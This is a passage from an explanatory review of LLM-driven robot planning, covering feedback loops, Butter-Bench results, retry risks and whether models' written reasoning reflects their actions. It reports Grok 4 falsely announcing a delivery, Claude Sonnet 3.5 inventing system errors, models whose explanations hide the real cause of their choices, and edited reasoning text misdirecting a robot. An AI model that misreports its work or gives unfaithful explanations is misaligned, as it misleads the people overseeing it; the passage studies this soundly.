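Mehri Shervedani, Walter and Žefran (2025), in *From Vague Instructions to Task Plans*, tested two feedback loops in a simulated household. An LLM receives a user's vague remark, such as "I feel hungry", and a basic list of the objects and places in the room. The model proposes a task and its steps, revises them using only the relevant details, and then writes a short Python program that calls the robot's skills.

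In the first loop, a person reads the program before it runs and says what is missing or what they would prefer. The model then rewrites it. In the second, the program runs in the simulator, and the model rewrites it after any error message. The "optimal code rate" is the share of tests in which the first loop produced a program the person accepted within a given number of rewrites. The "successful execution rate" is the share in which the program then ran successfully within a given number of further rewrites.

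There were 20 tests in kitchens (four requests in each of five floor plans), five in living rooms, five in bedrooms and ten in bathrooms. Each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, went through all 40. The table gives the mean of the four room types and the standard deviation between them, in percent, calculated from the results for each room type:

| Rewrites allowed | Code, GPT-4o | Code, GPT-4 | Code, GPT-3.5 | Execution, GPT-4o | Execution, GPT-4 | Execution, GPT-3.5 |
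|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 ± 25 | 36 ± 20 | 20 ± 28 | 68 ± 25 | 79 ± 17 | 64 ± 28 |
| 1 | 71 ± 13 | 94 ± 9 | 84 ± 20 | 89 ± 19 | 93 ± 10 | 99 ± 3 |
| 2 | 99 ± 3 | 94 ± 9 | 99 ± 3 | 94 ± 9 | 99 ± 3 | 99 ± 3 |
| 3 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 3 | 99 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 3 |
| 4 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| 5 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

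These standard deviations measure how much the code rate varied between types of room. After one rewrite, GPT-4o's code rate was 85% in kitchens, 60% in living rooms, 60% in bedrooms and 80% in bathrooms, and the standard deviation of those four rates is the 13 points in the table. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues present the standard deviations as a test of the models' randomness, and conclude that two or more rewrites make the responses more consistent. But they do not report giving a model the same request in the same room several times, so the study does not measure run-to-run variation.

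Success rates rose and came to differ less between rooms. The smaller differences follow largely from the higher rates, because the rooms cannot differ much once nearly every test succeeds in all of them. Even by this measure, GPT-4's code was no more consistent with two rewrites than with one. Some of the early differences may also be chance, since a single test in a living room or bedroom counts for 20 points.

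The final programs may still have become more alike, because a person was steering them towards a desired result. Testing this would require repeating each request in the same room with the same feedback and comparing the programs. The execution scores also overstate how well the method works, since the simulated robot performed every skill perfectly and the models are old.

In a separate test, GPT-4o had to decide whether the person or the robot should perform each skill. It assigned 76% of 282 skills correctly, while fixed rules assigned every skill correctly. With GPT-4o, only 25 of the 40 tasks ran in the best way.

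### Ten repeats of a balancing task

In *LLMs for Sensory-Motor Control*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2025) ran each model ten times under the same conditions. The models wrote control programs for simulated machines, such as a cart that has to keep a pole upright. After each trial, the model rewrote its program using a prompt that included how well the program had done and the sensor readings and movements from the last 20 steps.

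The score is the average number of steps the pole stays up over 20 attempts, with a maximum of 500. In one run, Qwen2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, began with rules that in practice reacted only to the pole's angle, and scored about 50. It then gave priority to how fast the pole was turning, and the score rose to 116, then 297, then 500 in the fourth round.

Carvalho and Nolfi made two versions of the task with altered number codes, so that the models could not reuse a memorised solution. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among ten runs:

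| Version and model | First program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| 1, gpt-oss | 42–500 | 500–500 |
| 1, Qwen2.5 | 42–44 | 67–500 |
| 1, Mistral Large | 9–9 | 53–500 |
| 2, gpt-oss | 10–486 | 500–500 |
| 2, Qwen2.5 | 9–50 | 500–500 |

This is direct evidence that feedback can either narrow or widen the spread between runs. With gpt-oss, feedback made all ten runs equally good. With Qwen2.5 on the first version, all ten programs were equally poor before feedback; afterwards, seven were perfect and the other three scored 67, 276 and 410. The average rose from 43 to 425, but the result of a single run became harder to predict.

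The "best program" column also makes the method look better than it is, because it shows only the best result from up to 100 rounds in each run. Two programs that both reach the maximum score of 500 may still move the cart quite differently.

### Acting to find out what the camera cannot show

A robot can also act to gather information. In *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks* (Sun, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a robot might be asked to stack the lighter of two blocks of the same size on the heavier one. GPT-4 first has the arm lift each block and put it down again. In one example, the force sensor read -1.22 for block A and -2.91 for block B, so the model identified B as the heavier block and had the arm place A on top.

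The formal term for this is a belief update. The robot has a belief $b$, which gives a probability for each possible state $s$ of the world. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = C \; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

where $P$ is the chance that the action changes state $s$ into $s'$, $O$ is the chance of the observation in the new state, and $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose both mugs in the kitchen have lids and the person wants the one with tea in it. The arm starts with a belief of 50% for each. It lifts the scarlet mug, and the sensor reads "heavy", which happens 90% of the time with a full mug and 20% with an empty one. The belief that the tea is in the scarlet mug rises to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)$, or 82%.

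An LLM reads the past observations as text and draws a conclusion in words instead of calculating it, which can go wrong in odd ways. Sun and colleagues saw plans that tried to weigh a block by reaching above it, and comparisons that used noise from the wrong axis of the force sensor. They therefore added a second prompt, the evaluator, to have an LLM state what information is missing and what the earlier observations imply.

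On the four tasks with hidden weights or blocks fixed to the table, the simulated robot succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with the evaluator and in 23 of 40 without it. A real arm with the evaluator succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. GPT-3.5 never succeeded at these tasks. Sun and colleagues checked every trial by hand, because a robot that stacks the blocks without weighing them gets the right answer half the time. Each trial had a new random layout, so these success rates do not measure agreement between runs.

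Acting to get information also has risks. Lifting a block is harmless, but lifting a lidded mug to learn whether it is full of hot tea could scald the person.

### Wrong reports and outdated states

Inaccurate reports can lead the model to choose the wrong next action. A false report of success, like the placeholder in Google's sample code, gives the model no sign that the gripper is empty. If the software reports failure while the gripper holds the mug, the model may open the gripper to try again and drop it. *Inner Monologue* found false reports of both kinds, and cases in which the planner ignored correct feedback.

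Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested the loop on a physical robot. The researchers, from the company Andon Labs, put LLMs in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. At each step the model received the state of the surroundings and chose one action, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model tried six tasks five times. The full task was to fetch butter from the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charger. Success rates, in percent, include these:

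| Controller | Full task | Find packages | Notice the user has moved | Wait for pickup | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 95 |

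The three humans steered the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

In the task where the user had moved, the map still showed them at their desk. The robot's camera could show that nobody was there, but in 30 trials no model asked where the person was or kept looking. An updated photograph does not help if the model still relies on an older entry in its prompt.

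A model can also produce a false success report itself, as Grok 4 did in the waiting task. After successfully driving to the delivery location, it sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and drove to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. A developer can reduce such errors by tying each report to something the robot can measure, such as the weight on its tray.

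Sharrock and colleagues started every trial from the same position and cleared the model's context between tasks, so the results also indicate how much runs varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the full task in two of five trials, which means 40% of pairs of runs had the same outcome. In the task with the absent user, every trial failed, so all pairs had the same outcome. These figures are rough because each task had only five trials and the light or object positions may have changed slightly.

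### Delay and moving people

By the time the robot acts, the scene may no longer match the observation. If something moves at speed $v$ and the observation is $\Delta t$ seconds old, the error in its position is up to

$$d = v \, \Delta t$$

A hand moving at half a metre per second can be a metre from where a two-second-old photograph shows it. To keep the error below five centimetres, taking the photograph, getting the model's answer and making the movement would together have to take no more than a tenth of a second. An LLM on a busy server can take several seconds just to answer.

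Robot companies reduce the delay by using smaller models for planning, though a smaller model may reason less well. Sharrock and colleagues give the example of Figure's original Helix system, whose planner had seven billion parameters. Faster planning does not help during a skill that ignores new images. In Sun and colleagues' system, each skill ran to its end using the positions observed at the start and could not avoid collisions on the way. The language model could receive information about a collision only after the skill had ended.

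### Growing prompts and unhelpful feedback

Each turn of the loop makes the prompt longer. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 300, the fiftieth prompt has 15,700. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 made more reasoning errors as its history grew, and sometimes weighed the blocks again although it already had the answer.

In Mandi and colleagues' tests, deleting the history helped with the cabinet but made the models fail every time at sweeping the floor, so it is not a general solution. Carvalho and Nolfi gave the model too little data. Their 20 steps were less than 1% of the data from each evaluation, and often did not include the moment when the program went wrong. A better compromise may be to keep the current state, the last few actions and every failure that the model has not yet resolved.

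During the early development of Butter-Bench, the robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had failed. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, repeatedly received the same instruction to dock. At first, it sensibly reported a battery level of 19% and a timeout, and suggested that a person check the dock. About twenty attempts later, its answers contained invented system errors, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

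The battery level, voltage and error message had stayed the same throughout, so the feedback gave the model no new information. Its earlier answers probably also made up more and more of the prompt, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, but a limit of three attempts would have ended this run while the model was still giving useful advice.

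### When the first failure does the damage

The model receives feedback about an action only after the robot has acted. If the gripper misses an object, the arm can try again, but if the arm tips a kettle over someone's hand, revising the plan can't undo the harm.

Retries can even make an injury more likely. Let $s$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, $h$ the chance that it causes harm and ends the task, and $f$ the chance that it fails harmlessly. With up to $n$ attempts,

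$$P(\text{success}) = s\,\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}, \qquad P(\text{harm}) = h\,\frac{1-f^n}{1-f}$$

The fraction is the same in both formulas, so retries multiply the chance of success and the chance of harm by the same factor. With the invented values $s = 70\%$, $h = 2\%$ and $f = 28\%$, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Mug delivered | Boiling water spilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 2.6% |
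| 3 | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 2.8% |

A study that reported only the success rate would show the improvement from 70% to 97% but not the increase in spills. The calculation assumes that the model learns nothing from a harmless failure. If the error message makes the next attempt safer, the overall chance of a spill rises less, but it cannot fall below the 2% chance on the first attempt.

In Butter-Bench, the robot drove towards some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, but it misjudged the movement and went over the edge. The photograph would have been useful feedback, but the robot had to make the dangerous movement to get it.

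Feedback can still prevent harm that develops over several steps. If the arm puts the kettle on the edge of the counter and the next photograph shows it there, the model has a chance to move the kettle back before it falls. An action that can injure someone immediately has to be checked before the arm moves.

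## Asking the model to explain what it attends to

Even when the prompt states that a kettle holds boiling water, the model may write a plan that doesn't account for it. An explanatory hint is an instruction to write down which objects and hazards matter, and why, before planning. The hint's only direct effect is to put the model's explanation in the text before the plan. Facts about the scene must still come from the camera or the description in the prompt.

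### Four ways to get an explanation

The cheapest way is a request in the prompt, which any operator can add:

```
Before you plan, list the objects that matter for this request
and anything that could injure a person. Give a reason for each.
Then write the plan.
```

A developer can also put a worked example in the prompt. The example gives a request about a different scene, lists the relevant objects and hazards with a reason for each, and ends with the plan. The model tends to answer in the same form. As with the apples in SayCan's prompt, a narrow set of examples can mislead the model. If every example warns about a kettle, the model may list the kettle and miss the knife.

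The third way is to train a VLA to write its reasoning before it moves the robot. This requires access to the weights and a large set of demonstrations with written reasoning, so developers can do it but most operators cannot.

The last way is to wait until the arm has handed over the burgundy mug and then ask why. This explanation can't change the action, because the model has already produced the action by then. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the action. If the reasoning comes first,

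$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r)$$

and the second factor allows the reasoning to influence the action. If an explanation $e$ comes afterwards,

$$P(a, e \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\; P(e \mid x, a)$$

and the probability of the action does not contain $e$ at all. A late explanation can still affect the next action if it stays in the prompt, or if a person reads it and steps in.

An operator may not notice that the model is explaining its plan only after writing it. This happens when the required answer has a field called `plan` followed by a field called `reason`. Swapping the two fields takes no extra effort and puts the reason first. Some models reason in a hidden passage before they answer, which can affect the plan, but a reason given after the plan is still separate text written later.

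The first formula shows only that reasoning can influence the action. A model may have learned to produce nearly the same action whatever the reasoning contains, in which case $P(a \mid x, r)$ hardly changes with $r$.

### The hint applied to the two mugs

Suppose the kitchen arm receives the hint above together with the full description of the counter. The table shows four invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Explanation before the plan | Plan |
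|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Two mugs are reddish, and the scarlet one is the user's. The kettle is hot, so leave it alone. | `locate(scarlet_mug)`, `pick(scarlet_mug)`, `hand_over(scarlet_mug)` |
| False | The burgundy mug is the red one. The kettle is empty and in the way. | `pick(kettle)`, `place(kettle, counter_edge)`, `pick(burgundy_mug)`, `hand_over(burgundy_mug)` |
| Ignored | The same as the helpful one | `pick(burgundy_mug)`, `hand_over(burgundy_mug)` |
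| Right by coincidence | The same as the helpful one | The same as the helpful one, but the model would have chosen the left-hand mug whatever its colour |

The false explanation makes the plan worse, but it helps a person who reads it before the arm moves, because anyone at the counter can see that the kettle is steaming and notice the error. The ignored explanation is worse for the reader, because someone who reads only the reasons will be reassured even though the arm is about to fetch the wrong mug.

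The explanation is true, the plan is correct and the two match, so nobody can tell from reading them that the match is a coincidence. The fault appears only when somebody swaps the mugs and the arm reaches left again, with an equally sensible explanation.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selected the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

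### Training a model to reason before it moves

The best-known early experiment is *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), by Zawalski and colleagues. They trained OpenVLA to write out a plan, the current subtask, the next movement, and the positions of objects and the gripper before each action. This raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from the training data, without any new robot demonstrations.

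Because the reasoning was ordinary text, a person could also correct it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite the reasoning once per attempt, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Both results are average success rates. They show that reasoning helped and that the robot used the corrections, but not whether repeated runs became more alike.

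Google DeepMind used the idea in Gemini Robotics 1.5, a VLA from September 2025 that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language between movements. Google said this helps the robot complete longer tasks and lets users follow what it is doing. The second benefit depends on whether the written reasoning matches how the model actually chooses its movements, and a higher success rate cannot show that it does.

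Some developers also train the model to check its own plan. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) criticises the reasoning traces of driving models because they often comment only once on the scene and the action. Its own model proposes a plan, such as accelerating towards an intersection, and predicts what would happen if it followed that plan. If the result is undesirable, it revises the plan before producing the final path, for example by slowing down early and giving way. In the kitchen, the model would predict what happens to the kettle after `place(kettle, counter_edge)`. Like any other reasoning, this check depends on correct premises, so a model that wrongly treats the kettle as empty will keep the plan.

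### LM-X: progress, next event and uncertainty

Explanations can take forms other than words. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA of about six billion parameters to output three signals with every movement: an estimate of how well the task is progressing, a prediction of the movements up to the next important event, such as closing the gripper on an object, and an estimate of how reliable the current command is.

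The progress signal comes from a simple scoring rule. Each step costs one point, reaching the goal costs nothing, and failing costs a large extra penalty $C$. The target at time $t$ is the sum of all scores from then until the end, at time $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

With 40 steps left in a successful attempt, the target is -40, and it rises to 0 at the end. In a failed attempt, the penalty keeps it far lower. The model needs examples of failure to learn the difference, so Lou and colleagues included over 1,000 hours of failed attempts among more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings.

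The progress estimate feeds into the event prediction, and both can feed into the movement. Before the full training run, which took 20 days on 64 GPUs, Lou and colleagues tested the design on five simulated tasks with 50 trials each:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Movements only | 63.6% |
| With progress | 68.8% |
| With next event | 64.0% |
| With uncertainty | 65.2% |
| All three, added only in the final training stage | 72.8% |
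| All three, trained together with movement from the start | 79.6% |

The 16-point gain over the version without signals is substantial. The last two rows differ by 6.8 points (17 trials out of 250), and each version was trained only once, so chance could explain part of that gap.

On seven real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per task, the fully trained LM-X averaged 73.5%, compared with 50.7% for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4% for π0.5. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show how much the three signals contributed. For inserting a small part, the results table lists LM-X at 80% and GR00T at 20% but gives the difference as 40 points. A score of 60% for LM-X would fit both that difference and the average that Lou and colleagues report without the tableware task, and would lower LM-X's overall average to 70.7%.

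All of these figures measure average success. Lou and colleagues call the complete model "markedly more consistent" because it improved on all five simulated tasks, but they did not compare the movements in repeated runs of the same scene.

The signals matched events fairly well. The progress estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with true progress, where 1 means perfect ordering. In one sorting task, the estimate fell when the robot gave up on a yellow object without grasping it and turned to a green one. Sudden jumps in uncertainty came on average 1.54 seconds before a failure, with the threshold set to give a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts. Lou and colleagues did not use these warnings to stop or slow the robot.

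However, a signal can track progress for the wrong reason. In the same sorting task, the estimate rose when the right gripper entered the camera's view and fell when both grippers left it. Lou and colleagues interpret this as a response to the robot starting and interrupting its work. The estimate would also change this way if the model had learned that visible hands usually mean progress, and they list hand visibility among the shortcuts the model may be using. They have not yet run the tests that could distinguish these explanations.

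Lou and colleagues decided for each task whether the part of the model that generates movements should receive the event prediction. The simulated robot opened the microwave in 2% of trials with the prediction and 62% without it. They withheld the prediction in three of the five simulated tasks and four of the seven real ones. In those tasks, the predicted event can still match the movement, because both come from the same camera images and the same underlying network. But an operator who saw the prediction on a screen would be seeing something that the movement generator never received.

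### Higher success and agreement between runs

A hint adds a step at which two runs can diverge. The chance of an action is an average over all the explanations the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r)$$

Asking for a reason makes the plans more alike if the model nearly always writes the same one, but less alike if it alternates between two reasons and follows whichever it has written. In the invented numerical example below, the plan follows the stated choice of mug 99% of the time.

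| Situation | Scarlet mug chosen | Agreement on the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided model, no hint | 60% | 52% |
| Same model, hint leads to the scarlet mug in 95% of explanations | 94% | 89% |
| Fairly decided model, no hint | 90% | 82% |
| Same model, hint leads to the scarlet mug in 70% of explanations | 70% | 58% |

The third and fourth rows could describe a model that usually picks the right mug but, when it has to give reasons, sometimes generates an argument for the mug that is easier to reach.

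To find out which effect a hint has on a real robot, a tester would run the same photograph, request and scene description many times with and without the hint, then compare the plans and count the successes. Lou and colleagues compared different trained models, and Zawalski and colleagues changed the training, so neither experiment isolates the effect of adding a hint to the prompt or measures agreement between plans.

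Chakraborty and colleagues came closer to the first half of this test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which invented more objects when it reasoned before answering. However, they used a general reasoning mode rather than asking the model to name hazards, and this comparison, too, was between averages. An operator who adds a hint therefore has to measure its effect on both success and agreement, because improving one may not improve the other.

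### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a tester can change only the stated reasoning and check whether the action changes too. The tester can also change only the suspected real cause, such as the position of a mug, and check whether the action changes with no mention of that cause in the explanation.

Turpin and colleagues used the second method on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons that sounded relevant to the question.

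*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. Researchers added a hint about the answer to the question. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old and the percentages would differ for current ones, but the test still applies. For the kitchen robot, the hidden cause could be that the wanted mug was on the left in every example.

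Written reasoning can still matter despite these results. Trinh and colleagues cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which forcing a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning changed the final answer to match. The argument behind those experiments is that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps must contain the real computation. This applies to a long calculation, but it may not apply to reaching for a mug, which many VLAs do without writing anything.

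A test in *Fast ECoT* (2025) supports that suspicion. It stops a robot model after the first $i$ steps of its reasoning, forces it to act, and measures how far the action differs from the one it produces after the full reasoning. A large difference means the skipped steps affected the action. The difference was notably small when the model acted with no reasoning at all. *Fast ECoT* attributes this to the model's origin in OpenVLA, which was trained to act without reasoning, an ability the model probably kept.

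### Changing the reasoning of a robot

Trinh and colleagues ran a more direct test on DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes a short piece of reasoning before every ten small movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene. A program replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

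Each condition had 600 simulated attempts. The last column gives the change in success rate compared with unaltered text. The third row is calculated from two differences that Trinh and colleagues report.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | – |
| Correct | Altered | -20.8 points |
| Altered | Written by the model from the altered instruction | -85.8 points |
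| Altered | Correct | -38.0 points |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and starting positions. Supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points, more than half of those lost to the wrong instruction, so the reasoning did affect the result.

But the instruction also affected the outcome. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the unaltered runs, but it remained 38 points lower. A wrong instruction with correct reasoning also reduced success more than a correct instruction with wrong reasoning. The movement generator receives both texts and the image, so it can follow the instruction without relying on the reasoning.

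Models differ in how closely they follow the reasoning rather than the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, TRAP, that paired reasoning with mismatched instructions. The model GraspVLA completed the task named in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one named in the instruction.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also found a large effect when it replaced a model's reasoning with injected text. On navigation decisions, the model's F1 score, which combines how many of its decisions were right with how many of the right decisions it found, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The score fell by a similar amount in a second test, which checked whether the model had merely copied phrases such as "turn right" from the injected text. But when the same model had to generate a path, its average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The intervention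 was weaker for that task because the injected text contained fewer direction words, but the result still suggests that reasoning may not influence every output equally.

### When correct reasoning does not help

The experiments above put wrong text into the model or replaced text that was deliberately wrong. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting a model's own mistakes. They trained a second model, TRUST, to predict from unfinished reasoning whether it would turn out correct. When TRUST predicted a poor result, it steered the robot model towards better next words without changing that model's weights.

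They tried this on DeepThinkVLA and on Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's reasoning model for self-driving cars. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was correct.

| | Alpamayo 1.5 | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning before | 75.9% | 69.3% (whether the gripper holds an object), 68.8% (choice of action) |
| Correct reasoning after | 90.0% | 90.2%, 85.9% |
| Effect on behaviour | 30.4% fewer collisions in difficult scenes | Task success largely unchanged over 1,509 simulated attempts |

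In one driving example, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on. After Karnik and colleagues replaced that reasoning with reasoning about the arrow, the model predicted that the car would slow towards a stop, and the error in its predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. In the robot example, DeepThinkVLA wrote that the gripper was holding a packet of cream cheese when the gripper was still approaching it. Correcting that statement hardly changed the next movements.

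Karnik and colleagues' summary of Trinh and colleagues' earlier work on DeepThinkVLA suggests why this result seems to conflict with theirs. DeepThinkVLA's movement generator responded to the names of objects but hardly to the order of steps or to words about position. Trinh and colleagues changed those names in a scene where the robot needed text to identify the goal. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was always correct, so the model could already find the right object, and better statements about the gripper could help only a little.

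If the kitchen arm used a model like DeepThinkVLA, changing "burgundy" to "scarlet" in its reasoning might well change which mug it fetched, but adding the safety instruction "move around the kettle, not over it" might not change its path. A person reading the reasoning would probably consider that instruction the most important sentence.

Correcting reasoning while the model writes it is also slow. With TRUST, each DeepThinkVLA step took 4.4 seconds on a data-centre GPU and produced only ten small movements. Karnik and colleagues averaged their outcome measures over many scenes, so their results do not show whether the corrected models behaved more consistently from run to run.

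*Do What You Say* (2025) tries to correct the mismatch between a written plan and the physical result of the movements while the robot is operating. It calls this mismatch the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap". The method keeps the plan fixed, generates several candidate movements and selects one that follows the plan. This can make the arm do what the plan describes, which is useful if the plan is right, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that plan.

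### Changing the scene instead

Foutter and colleagues examined whether driving models that predict better paths also give better explanations. They first compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, one from before and one from after training that rewarded accurate paths. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The later version often predicted better paths even where its explanations were unchanged or worse, so better driving was not evidence of better explanations.

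They then split each explanation into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and checked five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, and the path against both the decision and the justification. If $R$ is 1 for a link that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, the score for the whole explanation is

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{i=1}^{5} R_i$$

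so a single broken link makes it 0. The table shows three versions of their own driving model on about 20,000 German road scenes.

| Training | Average path error | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| With a reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| With rewards for accurate paths and consistent explanations | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency made explanations fit the driving much more often but made the paths slightly less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the fit in this test and had also supplied the labels for training the reward, so part of the gain may reflect how that one model judges consistency.

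Even a perfect score would not prove that the model is faithful. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful model must produce consistent explanations, but an unfaithful model can produce them too, because it can compute its action in some other way and still write a matching explanation. In the kitchen table, the outcome that was right by coincidence would pass all five checks.

For that reason, they also changed the supposed cause by editing hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, into 66 road scenes. They then checked whether the explanation and the path both responded, and whether they did so for the same reason. With a cyclist in the road, the version trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would give way but steered without braking.

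The version trained for consistency passed in 7.6% of the scenes (about five) and Alpamayo in 4.6% (about three). Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. None of the models had seen artificially edited images in training, so they could score higher on real hazards. Even so, scores this low give little reason to trust that such a model will brake when its explanation says it will.

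### Attention maps and internal features

A written list of important objects is sometimes confused with the model's attention in the technical sense. Inside a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, every token collects information from other tokens, including those that represent patches of the image. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

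where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes for the two tokens. An attention map colours each patch of the photograph by its weight. When the model writes "the kettle is hot", the map may be brightest on the kettle, on the mug or on an empty piece of counter.

An attention map comes from the model's computation, which a written explanation may not describe. But a bright patch on the map did not necessarily affect the action. A patch's contribution depends on the information that the attention weight multiplies as well as on the weight itself, and later layers can discard that contribution. A large model also has hundreds of these maps, so a person looking for one that highlights a kettle has a good chance of finding it. To learn whether the kettle affected the plan, a tester has to cover or remove it and see whether the plan changes.

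Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked at the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ are the same for every input $x$, and only the strengths $f_i(x)$ change. Häon and colleagues listed the tokens that each vector makes most likely. Many lists had a recognisable theme, such as speed or upward movement, even though the model had been trained to output only robot actions.

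They then fixed the strengths of 10 or 20 vectors with a "fast" or "slow" theme while OpenVLA carried out ten simulated tasks. The "fast" vectors produced movements about 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones. In another test, activating vectors with an "up" theme in all layers raised the gripper by an average of 0.098 simulator units, compared with 0.086 in the later layers only and 0.007 in the early layers only.

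This is stronger evidence than a written reason or an attention map, because the researchers changed an internal quantity and the movement changed. However, the experiment shows only that the "fast" vectors can speed up the arm, and a particular fast movement may have had another cause. Themes such as "fast" are also much simpler than a reason such as "the kettle is hot, so choose the other route". The method also requires access to the weights, which users of Gemini Robotics ER 2 do not have. Wu and colleagues consider uninterpretable components a major reason why altered wording and images can mislead robots.

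### The case for explanations that may be unfaithful

Supporters of explanatory hints can cite results that hold whether or not the model's explanations are faithful. Zawalski and colleagues' robot completed more tasks when it reasoned first, and Alpamayo had fewer collisions when its reasoning was corrected. An operator who wants more mugs delivered can measure that gain directly, without needing to know how the model made each choice.

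An explanation can also reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the plan alone. For example, `pick(kettle)` might be sensible if the kettle is empty. If the model has written that the kettle is empty, a person who can see steam knows what to correct. This works only if the arm waits long enough for someone to read the explanation, and if that person checks it against the kitchen instead of judging whether it sounds reasonable. The correction also helps more when it changes the movement, as it did with the yellow arrow, than when it doesn't, as with the cream cheese.

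Because the reasoning influences the movement, anyone who can edit the text between them can misdirect the robot without touching the camera or the instruction, as Trinh and colleagues note. A supervisor can edit this text to repair a plan, but an intruder or a software fault can also corrupt it.

Critics have the stronger argument when somebody needs to know why the robot acted. Suppose the arm scalds a person and its log contains the sentence "the kettle is cold, so it is safe to lift". The model may have lifted the kettle because of that belief, or equally because most of its training scenes had something to move in that position, and produced the sentence to fit. An investigator who accepts the sentence might add a temperature reading to the prompt and return the robot to service, and the robot might then lift the next hot kettle and give a different explanation. To establish the cause,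 the investigator would have to repeat the scene with a safe substitute for the boiling water, change the stated temperature and the kettle's position separately, and record which change stops the arm from lifting the kettle.

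## Detecting disagreement and asking a person for help

A model that is almost equally likely to choose either of two mugs can still give a convincing reason for its choice. Asking it for several plans is a better way to detect this uncertainty than reading its explanation. If the plans use different mugs, the robot can stop and ask which one the person wants.

### Comparing several plans before acting

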